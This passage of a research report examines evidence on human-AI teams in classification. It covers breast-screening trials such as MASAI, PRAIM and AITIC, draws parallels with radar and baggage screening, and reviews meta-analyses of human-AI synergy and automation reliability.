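The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported reading did not increase interval cancers by more than 20 per cent. It narrowly succeeded, since the results are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", but the interval cancers alone cannot establish this.

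The difference in hit rates was statistically significant, but the two rates are hard to compare because they are based on different numbers of cancers. The hit rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which was 338 out of 420 with AI support and 262 out of 355 without. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, and a difference of 65 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. AI-supported reading probably found many cancers that, without AI support, would still have been undiagnosed after two years.

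Some of those cancers would have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have harmed the woman, and finding such cancers is called overdiagnosis. If all the extra cancers were dangerous and the double-reading group had as many that went undetected, double reading's true hit rate was about 63 per cent, 18 points below that of AI-supported reading. If none of them were dangerous, AI-supported reading caught about 77 per cent of the dangerous cancers, 3 points more than double reading.

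The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning that the abnormal cells had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and the lowest-grade in situ cancers did not increase. This is some evidence against widespread overdiagnosis, but doctors treat the cancers they find, so nobody can observe what an individual tumour would have done without treatment. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that none of MASAI's analyses was designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

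Waiting for follow-up to show which women had cancer also means that the results apply to old software. MASAI's interval cancer results appeared in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman joined. In the German study PRAIM, the manufacturer updated the product ten times in about twenty months, including three changes to the AI models.

### PRAIM: when radiologists choose whether to use the AI

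PRAIM was much larger than MASAI and closer to everyday practice. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 German sites screened 463,094 women, using mammography machines from five manufacturers. MASAI had 16 radiologists, one kind of machine and a single reading centre. But PRAIM was observational, and the radiologists decided for each mammogram whether to open it in the AI's viewing software. A woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists did so.

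The software, Vara MG, tagged more than half of all mammograms as "normal" in the worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5 per cent. If a radiologist judged one of these mammograms clear, an alert showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

The "normal" tags were visible before the radiologists chose their software. Some read the tagged images in the AI viewer and switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom function. This could make the AI seem to miss cancers even if it had no effect. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 mammograms are tagged normal and contain no cancers, while the other 4,000 contain 60. If radiologists use the AI for all the tagged mammograms and half of the others, the AI group will have 30 cancers in 8,000 mammograms (3.75 per 1,000) and the control group will have 30 in 2,000 (15 per 1,000).

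Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given which radiologists read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal.

| | AI group, unadjusted | Control group, unadjusted | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
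| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The adjustment more than doubled the apparent gain in detection, to 17.6 per cent. It also turned a 16 per cent increase in recalls, relative to the control group, into a 2.5 per cent decrease. The claim that AI support found more cancers without more recalls therefore depends on the statistical model.

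Eisemann and colleagues tested the model in several ways, including with a mock intervention that should have had no effect and appeared to have almost none. The model's estimates are probably much better than the raw figures. But the model can only correct for factors the researchers recorded and included, and a radiologist might also have switched programs because an image looked difficult.

Random assignment avoids this problem as long as researchers count people in the groups they were assigned to. In MASAI, the software failed to process the images of 342 women in the AI group, who then had ordinary double reading. Hernström and colleagues still counted them in the AI group, because images the software could not process may differ from the others.

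The increase in cancer detection in PRAIM is also less convincing than the increase in MASAI. After adjustment, 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women were in situ, and the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance.

The software's safety net alerted radiologists 2,233 times after they had judged an image clear, and they changed their minds in 1,077 cases. This led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so 38 per cent of these recalled women had cancer, about twice the usual share. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably true of most, though a second radiologist also read each image and might have caught some. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected had flagged a cancer.

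AI support may help less where only one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* reports that an American team found no significant change in detection or recalls.

### Images that nobody reads

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, which tested screening without a human reader for most images. Between 2022 and 2024, the trial put the mammograms of 31,301 women through both this procedure and ordinary double reading. In the AI procedure, the same version of Transpara as in MASAI cleared every image that scored 1 to 7, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

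| | Double reading | AI clears low-risk images |
|---|---|---|
| Images that nobody read | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers that the other procedure missed | 24 | 54 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 4.2% | 4.8% |

The AI procedure cut the reading workload by 63.6 per cent and found 15 per cent more cancers, but it also recalled about 15 per cent more women. The trial allowed a relative increase in recalls of at most 5 per cent, so the procedure failed the trial's test on recalls. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that it passed.

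A lower response criterion could account for only a few of the extra cancers. A rough calculation from signal detection theory suggests that the radiologists doing ordinary double reading would have found about five more if they had lowered their criterion until their false-alarm rate was also 4.8 per cent. The AI procedure found 30 more, so most of its gain seems to come from distinguishing cancers from other cases more accurately. This calculation assumes that the 252 cancers found by one or both procedures were the only ones present. If both procedures missed another 100, the lower criterion would still explain only about nine of the extra cancers.

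All 54 extra cancers were in images that two radiologists read with the AI's help, because clearing an image can't find a cancer. The AI procedure missed 24 cancers that double reading found, of which 11 were in images that the AI had cleared and 13 were in images that radiologists had read.

A clinic could keep the AI's help and still have two radiologists read the low-risk images. In AITIC, that would have taken about 39,800 readings to find 11 more cancers, or about 3,600 readings per cancer. Ordinary second reading takes about 2,300 readings per cancer, so it is more productive, but not drastically so.

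Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis scans, which build up a picture of the breast in layers, and two were in ordinary mammograms. Humans would have had to do about 2,000 readings of the cleared images per cancer for tomosynthesis and 10,800 for ordinary mammograms. The number of cancers is small, but the results suggest that a clinic should be more cautious with tomosynthesis than with ordinary mammograms when letting this version of the software clear images on its own.

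PRAIM supports the figure for ordinary mammograms. Radiologists there still read the 262,055 images that the AI tagged normal, and found 45 cancers among them, about one for every 11,600 readings. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women whose images had the tag, and 20 of them (one in 95) had cancer, compared with about one in six of the other women recalled in that group. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that automatically clearing all the tagged images would have left the AI group's recall rate 15 per cent below the control group's and its detection rate 16.7 per cent above.

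Those 20 cancers may understate what people could find. Radiologists found one cancer per 7,700 tagged images in the AI group but one per 4,300 in the control group, where they were not using the AI viewer. The difference is of borderline statistical significance, and different radiologists contributed to the two groups, but it would be expected if a "normal" tag made people look less carefully. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged images and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports an eye-tracking study that also suggests radiologists search less when an AI marks nothing. If so, a person who reads a cleared image after seeing the AI's verdict is a weaker safeguard than one who reads it before seeing the verdict.

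Neither study identifies the cancers that everyone missed. AITIC could not compare interval cancers between the two procedures because each woman went through both. Either procedure could lead to a recall for further tests, so an interval cancer would count against both. Testing whether clearing images leads to more interval cancers would require two separate groups, as in MASAI.

### From tumours to threats

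Sorting radar contacts or baggage resembles breast cancer screening because targets are rare and most of the work is dismissing harmless cases. MASAI's triage, in which one person checks the cases that the software rates as unlikely to be threats and two check the rest, could suit such work well. The software's thresholds would probably also need local adjustment. When British clinics ran Google's mammography AI on live cases without letting it affect decisions, the images differed enough from the earlier ones that its thresholds needed recalibrating.

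Clearing cases automatically is much riskier when someone is trying to get past the software. In AITIC, about 4 per cent of the known cancers were among the cleared images. Tumours do not adapt to the software, but a smuggler who discovered which bags it clears could pack accordingly. The share of threats that are cleared might then rise steeply, by an amount that cannot be estimated from breast screening trials.

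Radiologists also have more time than air-defence crews. They can discuss a doubtful case at a meeting, and a recalled woman has further tests before anyone treats her for cancer. A false alarm causes her anxiety and perhaps an unnecessary biopsy, but it can be corrected. An air-defence crew may have seconds to decide and no second test, so a procedure that tolerates three false alarms for every real target would be unacceptable if each alarm led to a missile launch.

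The largest difference may be in how easily mistakes can be found afterwards. The MASAI researchers could use Sweden's cancer registry to find women whose cancers the screening had missed. There is no comparable record of hostile drones that software labelled harmless and that flew home without attacking. A navy could have people check a random sample of the contacts that the software clears, but the sample would have to be very large. If the software missed one threat in every 1,800 cleared contacts, about AITIC's rate for cancers, more than half of all random samples of 1,000 would contain no missed threats.

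## What pooled results show about when AI helps

In breast screening, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than two radiologists without it. But in face matching, people helped by a good algorithm did worse than the algorithm alone. A meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many experiments, can show which outcome is more common and which factors tend to accompany it.

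Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured the human alone, the AI alone and the team. Many experiments tested several conditions, so the analysis combines 370 results.

### A common scale

Some of these experiments measured accuracy, others error rates or quality scores. Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

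g = J × (team's average − baseline's average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much participants' scores vary. J corrects for small samples, which otherwise exaggerate differences. With two groups of 20 people, J is about 0.98.

Suppose unaided radar operators average 80 per cent correct, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and operators with AI average 86.4 per cent. Without the correction, g is 0.64. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

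The same improvement in accuracy can produce different values of g, because participants' scores vary partly by luck. If everyone has a true accuracy of 80 per cent, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points when each person judges 20 cases, but only about 3 points when each judges 200. The longer test would give a larger g for an equally helpful AI. Some of the experiments used as few as 15 different images and others as many as 500, so g is a rough guide to how much accuracy an organisation would gain.

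### Better than people, worse than the better partner

| Comparison | Results | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team against the human alone | 370 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of human and AI | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks only | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Tasks with two possible answers | 132 | −0.53 | −0.76 to −0.31 |
| Tasks with several categories | 180 | 0.11 | −0.17 to 0.39 |
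| Human better than the AI | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| AI better than the human | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The first row measures augmentation and the others measure synergy. Teams usually beat people working alone, but on average they did worse than the better partner. The augmentation figure may be somewhat too high, because statistical tests suggested that journals had favoured experiments in which AI helped people. The same tests found no sign of publication bias in the synergy results.

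Most tasks in this report have two possible answers, such as hostile or harmless. The average loss for such tasks was about twice as large as for decision tasks in general. One possible reason is that agreement is less informative when there are only two labels. If a person and an AI are both wrong about a yes/no question, they must agree. With ten labels, two independent mistakes would rarely match, so agreement would be a good sign that the answer was right, and disagreement would be a good reason to look again. But the tasks with several categories may have had weaker AI systems, and the analysis can't rule out that explanation because it tested each factor separately.

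Results also varied widely around the averages. About 98 per cent of the variation in synergy reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance in who took part. Among the 315 results that measured accuracy in decision tasks, the team beat both the human alone and the AI alone in 140, or 44 per cent. Some of those wins were tiny and many came from the same experiments, but they show that teams don't always do worse than their better partner.

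### Whether better classifiers know when to trust the aid

The strongest predictor of synergy was which partner did better alone. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, suggests that a person who is better than the AI is probably also better at knowing when to trust it.

The hotel-review and bird tasks allow a rough test, because the AI was 73 per cent accurate in both. People alone were right about 55 per cent of the reviews and 81 per cent of the birds, and the teams scored 69 and 90 per cent. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, and people kept every answer that the AI agreed with, the scores imply the following:

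| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where only one partner was right | 48% | 36% |
| Share of these that the team got right | 60% | 86% |
| Share if the person always sided with the better partner | 69% | 61% |

People chose the right side far more often with birds, as Malone's explanation predicts. But their skill with birds may not be the only reason, since some participants also read descriptions of how accurate the AI was on that type of image.

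The wider pattern is weaker evidence for the explanation, because it could arise even if people were equally good at judging the AI in every task. For example, a person might accept the AI's answer in 60 per cent of the disagreements where it is right and 30 per cent of those where it is wrong. With the accuracies above, she would score about 70 per cent on reviews, 3 points below the AI, and about 83 per cent on birds, 2 points above her unaided score. Someone who makes the final decision starts from her own accuracy, so if the AI is more accurate, she has to make up the whole gap before there is any synergy.

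Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what synergy requires without assuming anything about how people think. If the team keeps every answer on which the partners agree, two conditions must hold:

- The person rescues more of the AI's wrong answers than she spoils of its right ones.
- The AI's advice corrects more of the person's wrong answers than it spoils of her right ones.

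The first condition is the break-even rule from face matching, and the second is the same rule reversed. When the AI is much better than the human, the second condition is easy to meet but the first is very hard.

In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found what they call a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI discourages people from correcting it. Participants in the face-matching trust experiment, by contrast, overruled more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones. Encouraging people to challenge the AI might help a team in the dominance trap, but it would probably have made those participants less accurate.

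### Almost no evidence about supervision

In over 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The results therefore provide very little evidence about how teams perform when people are on the loop rather than in it.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) classified the same 370 results by how the systems worked. Only two came from systems that carried out a decision unless a person vetoed it. All 370 came from laboratory or online experiments in which people had just one task, whereas a supervisor in a control room usually has several.

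The analysis includes an AI-alone baseline, so it gives some evidence about the effect of removing people from the decision. When the AI was a better classifier than the person, giving the person the final decision usually lowered accuracy compared with letting the AI decide. But we can't tell from most of the experiments whether letting a person veto the AI's decisions would have lowered accuracy less or more than having the AI advise a person who decides.

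Dividing the work is also nearly untested. Only three of the experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average synergy of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. In one of them, the AI classified the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person and referred the rest to people. The team was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for people alone and 75 per cent for the AI alone.

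### Generative AI

The AI systems in these experiments are now old, and many were simple even then. Just over a quarter of the results came from "shallow" models, which have no deep neural network, and 65 came from simulated systems whose answers the researchers controlled. Average synergy was −0.59 with shallow models and −0.02 with deep learning. It also rose from −0.56 in papers published in 2020 to 0.11 in those published in 2023, which might suggest that better AI was raising synergy.

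Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. As in the earlier review, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two partners working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Almost none of the experiments had appeared in that review.

The second figure rests on only 171 results, because more than nine in ten had no comparison with the AI alone. The analysis also mixes classification with writing and other creative work, and accuracy with speed, so −0.35 is not an estimate for classification. It does suggest that synergy has not become the norm as AI has become more capable. A stronger AI gives better advice, but the team must also beat that AI's higher score to show synergy.

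AI agents found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and had a different AI model check more, but they describe their own checks as a sanity check rather than a formal test. Many extraction errors could still have gone unnoticed. The agents also accepted only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so the newest models are probably underrepresented.

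### Explanations, confidence and feedback

Designers often try to improve these teams by showing people explanations of the AI's answers or its confidence levels. Neither made a significant difference in the 2024 review. Synergy averaged −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without, and −0.12 with confidence displays and −0.29 without. The people who judged coloured dots and those who looked for hostile ships also gained little from such information.

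In the 2026 analysis, experiments with explanations showed more augmentation, but this does not necessarily mean that people got better at spotting the AI's mistakes. If the AI is usually right, an explanation that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they also accept more of its errors. The fact-checkers who saw a language model's reasoning responded in much the same way.

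Berger and colleagues argue that most experiments gave people no chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. The typical experiment lasted one session, with 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback. The table gives Berger and colleagues' estimates of average synergy, with 95 per cent intervals.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
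|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Experiments with explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

When people saw explanations, feedback was associated with 0.60 more synergy, though the interval runs from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This would make sense if explanations give people something to check and they learn from feedback which explanations to believe.

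The evidence is still limited because none of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, and 36 of the 98 results with feedback came from a single paper. That paper's tasks or participants could explain much of the pattern.

Feedback alone is not enough. People in the first coloured-dot experiments received feedback after every image and still did worse than the aid. However, the aid's mistakes were unrelated to how an image looked, so there was no pattern to learn. Berger and colleagues examined three experiments case by case and found that people learned to follow a better AI only when they had informative signals.

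Some organisations could provide such feedback much more easily than others. An airport can tell a screener immediately that she has cleared a planted picture of a bomb. A radiologist may wait two years to learn that she missed a cancer, and a naval operator may never find out whether a distant contact was hostile.

### More automation, and what happens when it fails

Older research on automation is more informative about the choice between approval and supervision. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared different degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took over later stages of the work, such as choosing an action instead of just analysing information, or if it left the person less control within a stage.

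The analysis ranked the systems in each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if performance improves with every increase in automation and −1 if it always gets worse. Tau averaged 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. As automation increased, people tended to know less about what was going on, although their workload fell slightly.

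The trade-off was steepest in six experiments comparing software that only analysed information with software that also selected an action. Tau was 0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure is less reliable because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. Tau also records only the direction of a change, so it can't show how much accuracy fell.

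Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in complex workplaces at all. Their objection matters most for the exact figures. The basic mechanism is that people who rarely do a task are less ready to take it over. This does not depend on the type of software, so it probably applies to current AI.

However, the 2014 analysis covered breakdowns that people knew about. A modern classifier is more likely to keep running and give a wrong label that looks just like its correct ones. The analysis therefore supports rehearsing for an outage, but it doesn't show how many wrong labels a supervisor would catch.

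### The 70 per cent rule

Another well-known finding is that an aid must be right about 70 per cent of the time to be worth having. It comes from Wickens and Dixon's (2007) review of how people perform with imperfect diagnostic aids. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) reports that Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance, then fitted a line through the scores. The line crossed from harm to help at 70 per cent, with an interval from 63 to 77.

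Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using effect sizes from a partly different set of experiments. They estimated that aids start to help at 65 per cent reliability, but the interval around that estimate ran from 39 to 72 per cent. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much an aid helped.

All nine harmful results in the second analysis came from two studies by the same research group, in which people used the aid for a secondary task while operating an aircraft or drone. Without those studies, the analysis would have had no crossing point. A poor aid may do more harm when people are too busy to check it. By contrast, the people who matched faces with a system that was right 54.8 per cent of the time did about as well as they did alone.

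A fixed threshold is also a poor guide when targets are rare. The broken radar set that never reported anything hostile was right 90 per cent of the time, so it would pass easily. Rein and colleagues found this problem in software that warns air traffic controllers about possible collisions. The software passed their threshold if they counted all the harmless pairs of aircraft it had correctly ignored, but failed if they counted none.

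Most current AI systems are well over 70 per cent accurate on the tasks organisations give them, but their accuracy may be lower than that on the cases they refer to people. The fact-checking AI, for example, was less than 70 per cent accurate on the sentences it referred.

### The cases compared

The table lists the experiments and trials from the earlier sections alongside the pooled results. Some cases have more than one row because the person's role or the task changed the outcome.

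| Case | What the person controls | Better alone | Team beat the person alone? | Team beat the AI alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones, advice | Enters every label | About equal (AI estimated) | No clear difference | AI alone not measured |
| Drones, consent or veto | Confirms or may change each label | About equal (AI estimated) | Yes | AI alone not measured; probably yes |
| Aeroplanes | Final answer after advice | No real AI; advice right half the time | No for the public, unclear for cadets | No real AI |
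| Mines (novices) | Final answer on every image | About equal after practice | No | No |
| Hostile ships | Final answer | AI | Yes | No |
| Baggage, screener resolves alarms | May clear or add alarms | AI, for bombs in devices | Yes with trays; not measured with bags | No, for bombs in devices |
| Baggage, automatic decision | May only add alarms | Not established | Yes, with slightly more false alarms | Not established |
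| Face matching | Final answer | AI | Yes | No |
| Radar referral | Only the referred contacts | Person, given enough time | Person alone not measured | Not established |
| Factual claims, assistance | Final answer on every claim | AI | Yes | No |
| Factual claims, referral | Only the uncertain claims | AI | Yes | Yes, by about 2 points |
| Breast screening | Recalls, except where AI clears images | AI alone not measured | Yes for cancers found; more false alarms in one trial | AI alone not measured |

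In every row of the table where the AI was clearly better than the person and the person could overrule it on every case, the team did not beat the AI, which matches the pooled figure of −0.54. Among the arrangements with both baselines measured, only referral of factual claims beat a better AI. It did so by preventing people from overruling most of the AI's correct answers.

Baselines for AI working alone are missing more often in some fields than in others. Breast screening trials provide the best evidence from routine work, but researchers could not let software screen women alone just to measure its accuracy. The trials show that one radiologist with AI can do better than two radiologists, but not how much the radiologist adds to the AI.

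Vaccaro and colleagues found the clearest synergy when people were better than the AI. The radar experiment is the only row in the table that clearly fits that description, but it didn't measure how well the operators would have done alone, so it can't show whether the AI helped them.
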